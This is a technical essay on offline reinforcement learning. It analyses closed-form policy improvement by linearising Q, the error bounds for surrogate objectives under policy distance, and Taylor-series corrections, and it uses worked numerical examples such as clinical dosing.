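In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) linearise the objective in the action instead. They start from a common type of offline method, which maximises a learned Q-function in the logged states and penalises distance from the behaviour policy. Such methods usually train the new policy with many small gradient steps, and its scores can vary a lot with the random seed and with when training stops. This is a problem when nobody can test the policy before using it. Li and colleagues reason that the new action has to stay close to the behaviour policy's action anyway, so a linear approximation may be accurate enough, and it gives a formula for the best action.

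Let b be the behaviour action at which they take the tangent, and let q be the slope of Q with respect to the action at b. The approximation is

Q̄(s, a) = Q(s, b) + (a − b)ᵀq.

The tangent to Q is linear in the dose, whereas the surrogate is linear in the probability that the policy gives each dose. Suppose a policy moves half its probability from 0 ml of fluid to 500 ml. The surrogate uses the Q-values of both doses, however curved Q is between them. The tangent at 0 ml uses only the Q-value and slope there, and extrapolates to 500 ml. When Q is the behaviour policy's Q-function, choosing actions to maximise it in the logged states is the same as maximising the surrogate, so using the tangent adds a second approximation to the surrogate's own.

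### The solution for a Gaussian behaviour policy

Suppose that in a given state the behaviour policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix M. Li and colleagues take the tangent at b = m and look for a single action that maximises it, subject to a lower limit on the action's probability density under the behaviour policy. They set the limit at 1/τ of the density at the mean, where τ is at least 1. Taking logarithms of the Gaussian density turns the problem into

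maximise qᵀa subject to ½ (a − m)ᵀM⁻¹(a − m) ≤ ln τ.

The allowed actions form an ellipsoid around m, and a linear function reaches its maximum over an ellipsoid on the boundary. There, q is proportional to M⁻¹(a − m), so a − m points along Mq. Choosing the length that reaches the boundary gives

a = m + √( 2 ln τ / qᵀMq ) × Mq.

This formula is the TRPO step with the action in place of the parameters, M⁻¹ in place of H and ln τ in place of δ. Li and colleagues credit it to Optimistic Actor-Critic, an earlier online algorithm that used it to choose exploratory actions.

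With one action dimension and standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to a = m ± σ√(2 ln τ), where the sign matches that of the slope. The size of the slope has no effect, and τ alone determines how many standard deviations the action is from the mean. The action is at the mean when τ = 1, one standard deviation away when ln τ = 0.5, and two away when ln τ = 2. Li and colleagues point out that a large τ can push the action outside the range that the behaviour policy covers, where the tangent no longer approximates Q reliably.

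### When the tangent overshoots

In a one-step problem with Q(a) = −(a − 1)², the best action is 1. The behaviour policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the slope of Q at the mean is 2. The table gives gains relative to the mean action, assuming Q is known exactly.

| ln τ | Standard deviations from the mean | Action | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
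| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The error is the square of the distance moved. At τ = e² the prediction is twice the true gain, but the action is still the best one available, so a wrong prediction doesn't always mean a bad choice. At τ = e⁸ the action is so far past the peak that the true gain is zero, while the tangent predicts a gain of 4. The behaviour policy's density there is about 1/3,000 of its density at the mean, so a log would contain almost no similar actions to reveal the error.

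TRPO's line search would compare the new value of its objective with the old one, but the Gaussian formula takes the whole step without evaluating Q at the new action. In this example, evaluating Q there would show that the steps to 2 and 3 bring no improvement.

### Several kinds of behaviour in one log

Logs often combine decisions by people or policies that act differently. If half of the clinicians give a dose near 0 and the other half a dose near 2, a single Gaussian fitted to these doses has its mean near 1, a dose that nobody gives. Li and colleagues therefore also model the behaviour policy as a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of several Gaussian distributions. A limit on the density of a mixture can allow several separate regions of actions, and the formula above no longer applies.

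Two simpler expressions replace the mixture's log-density, and neither ever exceeds it. An action that meets the required minimum under either expression therefore also meets it under the mixture.

The first expression keeps only the component that gives the action the highest weighted density. The problem then splits into one Gaussian problem per component, each linearised at that component's mean, and the method picks one of the solutions. This works well when the components are clearly distinct. The second expression averages the components' log-densities, which produces a single ellipsoid centred on a compromise between the means. It suits components that overlap, and it is exact when there is only one. The algorithm computes one candidate action from each expression and keeps the one with the higher learned Q-value.

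The published formula for picking among the components ranks each solution by the product of the action and the slope at that component's mean. This wrongly leaves out the constant part of each tangent, which differs between components. With the Q-function above and two equally weighted components centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, a step of one standard deviation gives the actions 0.5 and 1.5. These are equally good, but the formula scores them 1 and −3. Comparing the Q-values directly, as the algorithm does when it chooses between its final two candidates, would avoid the problem.

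### A guarantee with two error terms

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one such step. With a chosen high probability,

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × E[ Q̄(s, π(s)) − Q̄(s, μ(s)) ] − 2/(1 − γ) × E[ c/√n(s, a) + T(s, a) ].

Here μ is the behaviour policy fitted to the log, and the first expectation is the gain the tangent predicts. The second subtracts two kinds of error. The *sampling error*, c/√n(s, a), shrinks as n(s, a) increases, where n(s, a) is the number of times the log contains action a in state s. The *Taylor error*, T(s, a), is the absolute difference between the tangent and the learned Q-function at the chosen action. It is zero where the tangent touches the curve, and more data would not remove it elsewhere.

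In the one-step example with Q known exactly, only the Taylor error remains. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 at one standard deviation, 0 at two, and −4 at four. The true gains are 0.75, 1 and 0, so the bound is correct but guarantees an improvement only for the shortest step.

The theorem has no separate term for surrogate error because its proof starts from the exact performance difference identity and both expectations are over the new policy's states. As a result, the log alone is not enough to compute the right-hand side. Averaging the same predicted gains over the logged states would reintroduce the surrogate error.

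The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas the method uses the slope of Q with respect to a continuous action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with continuous actions n(s, a) is zero almost everywhere, which makes the sampling term infinite. They suggest standard remedies, such as grouping similar states. As it stands, the theorem is more useful for distinguishing the sources of error than for certifying a particular policy.

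### The benchmark results

The experiments used D4RL, a public collection of logs that was then the standard test for offline methods. Nine of its datasets come from three simulated robots, a cheetah, a hopper and a walker. Each robot has one log from a medium-quality policy, one from a varied set of policies, and one from both a medium-quality policy and an expert. Scores are scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance.

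Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to each log, learned the behaviour policy's Q-function and applied the formula once. They repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds and ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes. The mean scores on the nine datasets totalled 757.0. The best baseline they listed, a one-step method that its developers had tuned for each dataset, totalled 716.0.

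However, the total of 757.0 includes one dataset on which the method did not use the tangent. The setting was ln τ = 0.5 for eight datasets and ln τ = 0 for the hopper's medium-and-expert log. At ln τ = 0, the method chooses the component mean with the highest learned Q-value. It scored 104.2 on that dataset, compared with 73.0 at ln τ = 0.5. Using ln τ = 0.5 throughout therefore lowers the total by 31.2 points, to 725.8.

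The 725.8 comes from a fairer comparison, in which every method used the same learned Q-function, fitted the behaviour policy in the same way and had one setting for all nine datasets:

| Method | Total score | Sum of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent formula, Gaussian mixture | 725.8 | 32.4 |
| Tangent formula, single Gaussian | 688.9 | 31.6 |
| Gradient training with a KL penalty, mixture | 671.2 | 89.1 |
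| Best of five sampled actions, mixture | 670.6 | 31.9 |

The formula scored higher than gradient training on average, and its scores varied much less between seeds. A good part of the advantage came from modelling the behaviour policy as a mixture, since the single-Gaussian version was only about 18 points ahead of gradient training.

An iterative version relearns the Q-function for the improved policy and applies the formula again, always starting from the behaviour policy. With ln τ = 1.5, a step of about 1.7 standard deviations, it scored 400.0 in total on six maze tasks, against 378.0 for the best listed baseline. This result is less clear because it comes from five seeds and the scores' standard deviations add up to 52.0.

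All these scores depend on choosing τ with a simulator. For the robot datasets, Li and colleagues tried five values of ln τ with three seeds each, chose the best value, and then ran seven more seeds. A hospital could not choose τ for a dosing policy this way.

### Is the Taylor error to blame?

In an appendix, Li and colleagues vary ln τ on each of the nine datasets and single out the hopper's medium-and-expert log as needing a much smaller value than the others. Another of their results suggests a cause other than the tangent, although the Taylor error does grow with the distance moved. The method that picks the best of several sampled actions evaluates the learned Q-function directly and uses no tangent. On the same log, its score with a mixture behaviour policy fell from 73.6 with two sampled actions to 25.3 with 100. More samples let it find actions with higher learned Q-values, and these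 made the hopper perform worse. Errors in the learned Q-function could explain this, as could the surrogate error if the new policy reached states that the log rarely contains.

In another appendix, Li and colleagues replace their Q-network with groups of simpler networks. Performance generally improved as the groups grew, which they attribute to more accurate estimates of the tangent's slope. Better slope estimates do not remove the error from linearisation itself, because even an exact tangent departs from a curved Q-function.

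None of these experiments isolates the Taylor error. That would require comparing the formula's action with the action that maximises the same learned Q-function over the same ellipsoid. The alternatives in the table share the Q-function but limit the new policy in different ways, so their scores differ for several reasons. A simpler check would be to evaluate the learned Q-function at the chosen action in each logged state and subtract the tangent's prediction. This gives T(s, a) for those states and needs no new data, but there is no comparable check for the surrogate error.

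### Shorter steps in later work

One way to reduce the Taylor error is to expand Q very close to the action being evaluated. *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also expands Q to first order in the action, but at a point only 0.001 away. It estimates the remainder at no more than 0.001²/2, or 0.0000005. The estimate assumes that the slope barely changes over that distance and replaces the second derivative of Q with the square of the first. That replacement can fail badly at a peak, where the slope is zero but the curvature is not. For a smooth Q-function, the remainder should still be tiny because the distance is so short.

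Another way is to divide a long step into shorter ones. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) trains a chain of policies in which the first stays close to the logged actions and each later policy stays close to the one before it. In theory, if the updates are smooth and the total change is small, dividing that change into more steps reduces the leading term in the chain's departure from the path that infinitely many tiny steps would follow. On nine D4RL locomotion tasks, longer chains built on TD3+BC, an established offline method, kept high returns over a wider range of total change.

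The quadratic example shows why this can help. One step of four standard deviations goes from 0 to 2 and gains nothing. Steps of one standard deviation, with a new tangent each time, go from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, the best action, where they stop because the slope is zero. But the example assumes that the Q-function is correct. If the learned Q-function wrongly peaked at 2, the shorter steps would lead there instead.

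## How close two policies must be for the surrogate to be accurate

Each term of the surrogate error is the change in a state's frequency times g(s), the average advantage of the new policy's actions in that state. Both factors are small when the two policies are close, so bounding the distance between the policies also bounds the error. This bound on the error has to hold for the worst possible decision process, and for most processes it is far larger than the actual error.

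### The proof in two steps

Let D(s) be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. D_max is its largest value in any state, and D_avg is its average over d^μ, the distribution of states in the log.

The proof begins with the condition that visits to a state have to come from somewhere, now written for the state distribution:

d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) P(s_0 = s′) + γ Σ_s d^π(s) P^π(s′|s),

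where P^π(s′|s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ when π chooses the action. Subtracting the same equation for μ removes the starting states, which the policies share:

d^π(s′) − d^μ(s′) = γ Σ_s [ d^π(s) − d^μ(s) ] P^π(s′|s) + γ Σ_s d^μ(s) [ P^π(s′|s) − P^μ(s′|s) ].

Let X be the total variation distance between d^π and d^μ. The first sum carries an existing difference forward by one step, which cannot enlarge it, so it contributes at most γX. The second sum is the new difference that arises when the policies act differently in the same states. Changing the action probabilities in s by D(s) changes the probabilities of the next state by at most D(s), so this sum contributes at most γ D_avg. Therefore X ≤ γX + γ D_avg, which rearranges to

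X ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × D_avg.

The factor γ/(1 − γ) reflects how small differences accumulate over time. It is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99.

The other step concerns g(s). Since μ's own advantages average to zero in every state, subtracting that average changes nothing:

g(s) = Σ_a [ π(a|s) − μ(a|s) ] A^μ(s, a).

The absolute differences in brackets add up to 2D(s). If A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, then |g(s)| ≤ 2 D(s) A_max.

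Now let g_max be the largest |g(s)| in any state. The sum in the error formula is at most 2X × g_max, so

|J(π) − L(π)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × D_avg × g_max ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × A_max × D_max².

Halving the distance in every state divides the last expression by four.

### Four versions of the bound

Kakade and Langford proved the earliest version, for mixtures that follow another policy π′ with probability α at each step and μ otherwise. D(s) is then at most α, and g(s) is α times the average advantage of π′. If ε is the largest absolute value of that average in any state, the argument above limits the error to 2γεα²/(1 − γ)². Their own bound is a little sharper:

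2γεα² / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

The sharper bound comes from considering when the mixture first uses π′. The mixture uses only μ for the first t steps with probability (1 − α)^t, and until it uses π′ it behaves exactly like μ. The distance between the state distributions of the mixture and μ at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, which never exceeds 1.

Few practical updates are mixtures with a fixed α. Training a neural network changes the action probabilities a lot in some states and hardly at all in others. In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) choose each new policy to maximise a lower bound on the improvement that holds for any pair of policies. Schulman and colleagues' bound also holds for any pair. One of their proofs extends Kakade and Langford's argument by running both policies with shared random numbers, arranged so that the policies choose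 the same action with probability at least 1 − D_max at each step. This gives the bound above with A_max and D_max².

Achiam and colleagues stop one inequality earlier, at the bound with D_avg and g_max. They note that replacing D_avg with D_max and bounding g_max in terms of D_max recovers the two previous results, up to factors that depend on the assumptions.

| Bound | New policies it covers | How the policy distance enters |
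|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | Mixtures of μ and one other policy | Mixing probability α, squared |
| Pirotta and colleagues | Any | Largest distance in any state, squared |
| Schulman and colleagues | Any | Largest distance in any state, squared |
| Achiam and colleagues | Any | Average distance over the logged states, times g_max |

Achiam and colleagues' bound is only partly an average, because g_max is still a maximum over all states, including states that never appear in the log.

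The bound in the table is their Corollary 1. Their Theorem 1 is more general because it allows any function f of the state in place of V^μ, with r + γf(s′) − f(s) in place of the advantage, so it also covers an inaccurate learned value function. With a wrong f, however, the replacement advantages no longer average to zero under μ, so g_max does not vanish as π approaches μ. The bound then shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the policy distance instead of its square.

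Kakade and Langford built an algorithm on their bound, and Pirotta and colleagues did the same with theirs. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither algorithm has a version for function approximation that keeps its guarantee of improvement at every step.

### A failed bound is weak evidence

If one of these bounds is small and the advantages are exact, the surrogate must be accurate, but it may still be accurate when the bound is large. The earlier example with two risky steps shows how far the bound can exceed the actual error. With γ = 0.9, harm at the second step has a weight of 0.9, so the expected cost cannot exceed 0.9.

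| Change in both risks | Actual error | Bound with D_avg and g_max | Bound with D_max² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.12 | 0.00036 | 0.0078 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.144 | 3.1 | 52 |

The bound with D_avg is about 22 times the actual error in both rows, and the one with D_max² is 360 times. For the larger change, neither bound is useful, since both exceed the highest possible cost. For the smaller change, the true cost is 0.0130 and the surrogate gives 0.0126, which is accurate enough for most purposes, yet the bound with D_max² would allow a true cost as high as 0.14.

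The bound with D_avg does better here mainly because the process is short. Once the process ends, it is treated as staying in a final state where both policies behave identically, and that state accounts for 89% of the discounted time.

Could a cleverer proof produce a much smaller bound? Not if it used only γ, A_max and D_max. Suppose a risky action moves a process permanently from state A to state B, and a risky action in B costs 1 each time. The process starts in A. The behaviour policy never takes either risk, while the new policy takes each with probability D at every step. Leaving A has no disadvantage under the behaviour policy, which would be careful in B, and the behaviour policy never visits B. The surrogate therefore predicts a cost of zero. The true expected cost is

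γD² / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − D)) ],

which approaches γD²/(1 − γ)² for small D. That is exactly a quarter of the bound with D_max², since A_max is 1. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.001, the true cost is 0.0090 and the bound is 0.040. So the general bound is at most four times too large for small changes in the worst process, even though it was 360 times too large in the two-step example. To do better, a proof needs some information about the process itself, such as how quickly it ends or whether the new policy can recover from a mistake.

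### Average and worst-case distance

Algorithms seldom limit the distance between policies in every state, because they only have data from a sample of states. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training language models, starts from a guarantee based on the worst-case divergence, then replaces that divergence with an average over the current batch "for tractability". TRPO also limits an average, keeping the mean KL divergence within δ = 0.01 in the robot experiments.

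The average distance between two policies can be small even if they differ greatly in a rarely visited state. Suppose the behaviour policy in the two-step example instead takes the first risk with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0.1, and the new policy raises these probabilities to 0.011 and 0.9. The total variation distance, averaged over the behaviour policy's decisions, is only 0.011. The average KL divergence D_KL(μ‖π), the direction that TRPO uses, is 0.0094, so this update is within TRPO's usual limit.

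The old policy's expected cost is 0.0001. The surrogate predicts a cost of 0.0019 for the new policy, but the true cost is 0.0099, about five times the prediction. The error of 0.008 is the product of the two changes, 0.01 and 0.8. This error is nearly 70 times the square of the average distance, so a bound equal to that square times a modest constant would be false here.

Such a change is also no less likely because the state is rare. When an optimiser maximises the surrogate under a limit on the average KL divergence, d^μ(s) multiplies both the gain from changing the policy in a state and the change's contribution to the average. These weights cancel, so if the optimiser can set the action probabilities separately in each state, the size of the change in a state depends on the advantages there and not on how often the state occurs.

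A squared average is enough under a stronger assumption. *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) bounds the error by c × γ/(1 − γ) × D_avg² for some constant c, provided the starting distribution is bounded away from zero in every state. Every state then has some minimum weight in the log. The example above breaks this condition because no trajectory starts in s1. Hospital data would also break it, unless some patients arrived in each of the conditions that treatment can produce.

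Achiam and colleagues did derive a guarantee for TRPO's average limit. Keeping the old policy is always allowed and has a predicted gain of zero, so the best allowed policy cannot have a negative predicted gain. Any loss must then come from the surrogate error, and Pinsker's inequality converts the KL limit into a limit on D_avg:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ −√(2δ) × γ g_max / (1 − γ)².

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already applied the same reasoning to TRPO. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about −1,400 × g_max. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected return can't fall by more than 100, so the guarantee is informative only when g_max is below about 0.07. TRPO doesn't limit g_max, but Achiam and colleagues observe that trust region steps usually improve the policy in practice, which suggests that errors are typically much smaller than the bound allows. The same inequality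 with its sign reversed limits how far the true expected cost can exceed the surrogate's.

Work from 2026 still starts from the worst-case distance. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) motivates its trust region with the bound that depends on the largest total variation distance in any state. Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, extend that bound to an objective that also rewards randomness in the policy, which adds a term for the largest KL divergence in any state. Their algorithm instead limits an average over visited states, which they acknowledge does not guarantee the worst-state bound.

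### Long horizons

The coefficient 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 360 when γ = 0.9 and 39,600 when γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up rewards over time and the other from the accumulating change in the state distribution. Li and colleagues prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that the region in which TRPO's theory guarantees improvement shrinks to the old policy alone as γ reaches 1. They consider γ = 1 necessary for language models.

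A process with a fixed number of steps H has a finite bound even without a discount. The state distribution at step t has moved by at most t × D_max, and adding up the errors over all the steps gives

|J(π) − L(π)| ≤ 2H(H − 1) × A_max × D_max².

For a hospital stay with 20 decisions, 2H(H − 1) is 760. Suppose no single treatment changes a patient's chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points compared with the clinicians' average choice. Guaranteeing a surrogate error of at most one percentage point then requires a D_max of at most about 0.011. The new policy could move only roughly one percentage point of probability between treatments in each state, which leaves little room for improvement.

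For processes that never end, the natural objective is the average reward per step. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, show that the bounds of Schulman and colleagues and of Achiam and colleagues become useless for this objective. Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into an average per step, but the guaranteed improvement still goes to minus infinity as γ approaches 1.

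Their replacement follows the same two-step proof with a different limit on how far the state distribution can move. It uses *Kemeny's constant*, the average number of steps needed to reach a target state, when the target is drawn according to how often the process visits each state in the long run. This number does not depend on where the process starts. If κ is its largest value under any policy, then the error in the average reward is at most

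2(κ − 1) × D_avg × g_max,

with long-run visits in D_avg and advantages defined for the average reward.

A small κ means that the state of the process soon stops depending on its earlier states, so an unusual action has little lasting effect. However, Kemeny's constant for n states is at least (n + 1)/2, so with 1,000 states κ − 1 is at least 499.5, however quickly that dependence fades. The theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other, which rules out death or any other permanent outcome.

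### The surrogate as the first term of a series

A bound limits the surrogate error, but it doesn't correct it. The Taylor expansion of Tang and colleagues does both. It writes the true value as

J(π) = J(μ) + L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + …,

where L_1 is the surrogate's predicted gain and the second-order term is

L_2 = E_μ[ Σ_t Σ_{t′>t} γ^{t′} (ρ_t − 1)(ρ_{t′} − 1) A^μ(s_{t′}, a_{t′}) ].

The correction at step t changes how likely the later state is, and the correction at step t′ changes the action taken there. All the averages are over trajectories from μ, so we can estimate L_2 from a log.

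In the example with three risky steps, the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.013 when the true cost is 0.125. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.061, and adding the third-order term makes it exact. With more steps and larger changes, a second-order correction may help much less. In the coin-tossing example with 20 decisions, it raises the estimate only from 0.00002 to 0.0002, when the true value is 1. The approximation first exceeds half the true value at the tenth order.

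The series need not converge when the process has no fixed end. Tang and colleagues measure the distance between policies as

‖π − μ‖₁ = max_s Σ_a |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)|,

which is 2D_max. Each further order multiplies the largest possible size of a term by

x = γ‖π − μ‖₁ / (1 − γ),

so the series converges if x is below 1, or equivalently if ‖π − μ‖₁ is below (1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is 0.111 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. In terms of total variation, the policies may differ by up to 0.056 or 0.0051 in any state.

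Like the error bounds, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-step example, ‖π − μ‖₁ is 0.8, far above either threshold, but the series is exact after three terms because there are no more steps to correct.

When x is below 1, the error after K terms is at most

x^(K+1) / [ γ(1 − γ)(1 − x) ] × R_max,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward for one step. The table shows this limit for γ = 0.9, as a multiple of R_max. The largest possible return is 10 on the same scale.

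| ‖π − μ‖₁ | x | Surrogate alone | With the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |

At a distance of 0.05, less than half the convergence threshold, the surrogate's guarantee still allows an error of up to 41% of the largest possible return. Reducing the distance to 0.01 lowers this limit by a factor of about 41, to about 1%. Including the second-order term cuts the limit by a factor of about 2 at a distance of 0.05 and by a factor of 11 at 0.01.

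For the surrogate alone, the series improves little on the earlier bounds. At a distance of 0.05, D_max is 0.025. If we know nothing about the advantages except that rewards are no larger than R_max, the bound with D_max² is 4.5 × R_max, close to the 4.1 in the table.

### What higher orders achieved in experiments

Tang and colleagues measured the approximation error in ten small, randomly generated decision processes with γ = 0.9. They drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and a fixed reward between −1 and 1 for each state and action. For each process, they fixed a random target policy and sampled a behaviour policy within a chosen distance of it. They then compared the target policy's true Q-function with approximations of orders 0, 1 and 2. The order-0 approximation is the behaviour policy's Q-function.

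With exact rewards, the error fell sharply with each order. Tang and colleagues then repeated the test with estimated rewards, starting every estimate at zero and learning from trajectories generated by the behaviour policy. The first- and second-order errors both rose, and they became more similar when the policies were close. This is expected because the missing higher-order terms are tiny for close policies, so most of the remaining error comes from the reward estimates.

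This test favours the approximations in two ways. Even the calculation with estimated rewards used the exact transition probabilities, which a log does not provide. The test also used a random pair of policies, whereas an optimiser picks the policy with the highest surrogate value, which tends to select policies whose surrogate value is too high.

Higher orders also make estimates noisier, because they multiply more ratios together. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) found a similar trade-off for a related series in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*. That series starts from values computed with a low discount factor and approximates values for a higher one. In a process with ten states and two actions, the exact error kept falling as they added terms. With estimates from ten trajectories, the error fell at first and later rose slightly. The best number of terms was smaller when the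 initial value estimates were noisier.

The 2020 paper also tested the second-order term on 57 Atari games. In the training setup, a central learner updates the policy while separate programs play the games with slightly older copies of it, so the data always come from a somewhat different policy. When the learner and these programs ran on one machine to keep this difference small, adding the second-order term gave a higher mean score after 400 million frames than using the surrogate alone.

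The results were closer on a distributed system with no added delay, where the second-order method scored higher than the first-order one on 33 games, lower on 18 and the same on 6. Its performance dropped less when Tang and colleagues delayed the policy updates sent to the players. On Crazy Climber, for example, the delay reduced the first-order score from 132,670 to 63,982 and the second-order score from 134,310 to 117,830.

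The second-order correction helped only marginally in a third test, which learned Q-values instead of a policy network. It worked best at 0.2 of its full weight, and at full weight the results were no better than without it.

These are game scores averaged over two or three runs, and they do not measure the surrogate error. The second-order agents also had no explicit trust region. Their players kept switching to newer copies of the policy, so even with long delays the learner eventually received data from states its own updates had led to.

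## What changes when the data are fixed

In online training, each new policy collects the data for the next surrogate, so a surrogate only has to be accurate for one update. An offline algorithm can also make any number of updates, but it always averages over the states that μ reached, so a series of small updates can move the policy far from the data even if each one looked safe.

### Four small steps

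In the example with two risky steps, suppose an algorithm raises both probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 in four updates of 0.1 each. An online algorithm runs each policy and builds a new surrogate from the results, while an offline algorithm keeps the surrogate built at μ.

| Both risks | True cost | Surrogate rebuilt at the previous policy | Surrogate built at μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
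| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The rebuilt surrogate is wrong by 0.01 at each step, and fresh data remove that error before the next one. The fixed surrogate's error grows to 0.16. Smaller steps would not reduce this error, because the surrogate is linear and four changes of 0.1 raise its prediction by as much as one change of 0.4.

Each policy in the table is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the one before it, but the last is 0.4 from μ. An offline trust region therefore has to limit the distance from μ itself.

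### Which Q-function?

An offline algorithm cannot observe d^π, but it can try to update the Q-function. The linear surrogate keeps Q^μ throughout. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, instead average the new policy's own value over the behaviour policy's states:

Σ_s d^μ(s) V^π(s) = Σ_s d^μ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a).

Their d^μ is the undiscounted long-run share of time in each state. *Neural Network Compatible Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) distinguishes "excursion" objectives from "alternate life" objectives. The formula above is an excursion objective, in which π takes over from a state μ has reached. An alternate-life objective uses the states π would reach by itself, as J(π) does.

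The gradient of the excursion objective has two parts. The first is the change in the action probabilities, weighted by Q^π. The second is the change in Q^π, which arises because the new policy also acts differently later. Degris and colleagues drop the second part because it is difficult to estimate from another policy's data. According to *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (2019), most off-policy actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy and a value function together, derive from the one by Degris and colleagues.

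The next table shows how fast the expected cost rises with each probability at the policy (0.5, 0.5) when the log comes from the policy (0.1, 0.1).

| Calculation | States | Q-function | Slope in p1 | Slope in p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected cost | d^π | Q^π | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Degris and colleagues' approximation | d^μ | Q^π | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Linear surrogate | d^μ | Q^μ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Re-estimating Q for the new policy corrects the first slope. The new policy takes the second risk half the time, so an extra visit to s1 has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.1 under the old policy. The second slope remains wrong because it depends on how often trajectories reach s1, and the logged states still give s1 a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

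Wrong weights do little harm if each state has its own parameters. Degris and colleagues prove that a small enough step then does not reduce the value of any state, and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) also relies on this result. Neural networks share parameters between states, so the guarantee can fail. Suppose changing one parameter lowers p1 by 0.01 and raises p2 by 0.02. The approximate change in cost is −0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = −0.003, so the step appears to be an improvement. But the true cost rises from 0.25 to 0.49 × 0.52 = 0.2548. The excursion objective also gets worse, because the cost rises from both the start and s1.

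Degris and colleagues originally claimed that their approximation also worked for policies with shared parameters, but an erratum limits the theorems to tabular policies. *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation* (2018) makes the related criticism that the policy update does not, on average, follow the gradient of the objective it is meant to maximise.

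### Small steps far from the data

Re-estimating Q also changes how quickly the error shrinks. Suppose an algorithm has already reached a policy π_k and considers a further step to π. Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, approximate the gain by averaging π_k's advantages over the logged states, since π_k may not run to collect its own. Let g_k(s) be the average advantage of π's actions in state s, measured against π_k. The performance difference identity then gives the error exactly:

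true gain − predicted gain = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s [ d^π(s) − d^μ(s) ] × g_k(s).

As π approaches π_k, g_k(s) goes to zero but the difference in brackets doesn't, because π_k already differs from μ. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to the step size, whereas an online surrogate's error shrinks with the square of the step size.

Raising both probabilities by 0.01 from (0.5, 0.5) adds 0.0101 to the true cost. An online surrogate predicts an increase of 0.0100, while the surrogate that uses logged states predicts 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006, which is about 40% too low. Halving the step leaves that prediction about 40% too low, so a smaller step does not remove the relative error once the policy has moved away from the data.

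An exact Q^π would eliminate the surrogate error. Both policies start in the same states, so averaging V^π over the logged starting states would give J(π). The only difficulty would then be estimating Q^π. An algorithm can estimate Q^μ from what followed the logged actions, but to estimate Q^π it usually adds each logged reward to its own estimate for the action that π would take next. If the log seldom contains that action, the algorithm has little data for that estimate, and any error in it spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

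### Errors from a finite log

Estimation error adds to the surrogate error. In the two-step example, 1,000 logged episodes contain about 100 visits to s1 and 10 risky actions there. The number of harmful episodes varies from log to log with a standard deviation of about 3.1. For the policy (0.5, 0.5), the surrogate weights each harmful episode by 9, so its estimate is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.028. Full importance sampling weights each by 25 and gives 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.079. A log of 100,000 episodes would cut both standard deviations by a factor of ten, but the surrogate estimate would still be too low by 0.16.

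With only 100 episodes, 37% of logs would contain no harmful episode. From such a log, both methods would estimate a cost of zero for every new policy, however harmful. The surrogate's error bounds don't account for this error, because they assume exact advantages.

The behaviour policy's probabilities are often estimates as well. From 100 visits to s1, the estimate of p2 has a standard error of 0.03. An estimate of 0.07 or 0.13 instead of 0.1 changes the importance ratio for the new policy's risky action from 5 to 7.1 or 3.8. Many algorithms also start from an imitation of μ instead of μ itself. Zhuang and colleagues, for example, state that the policy they improve is the imitation.

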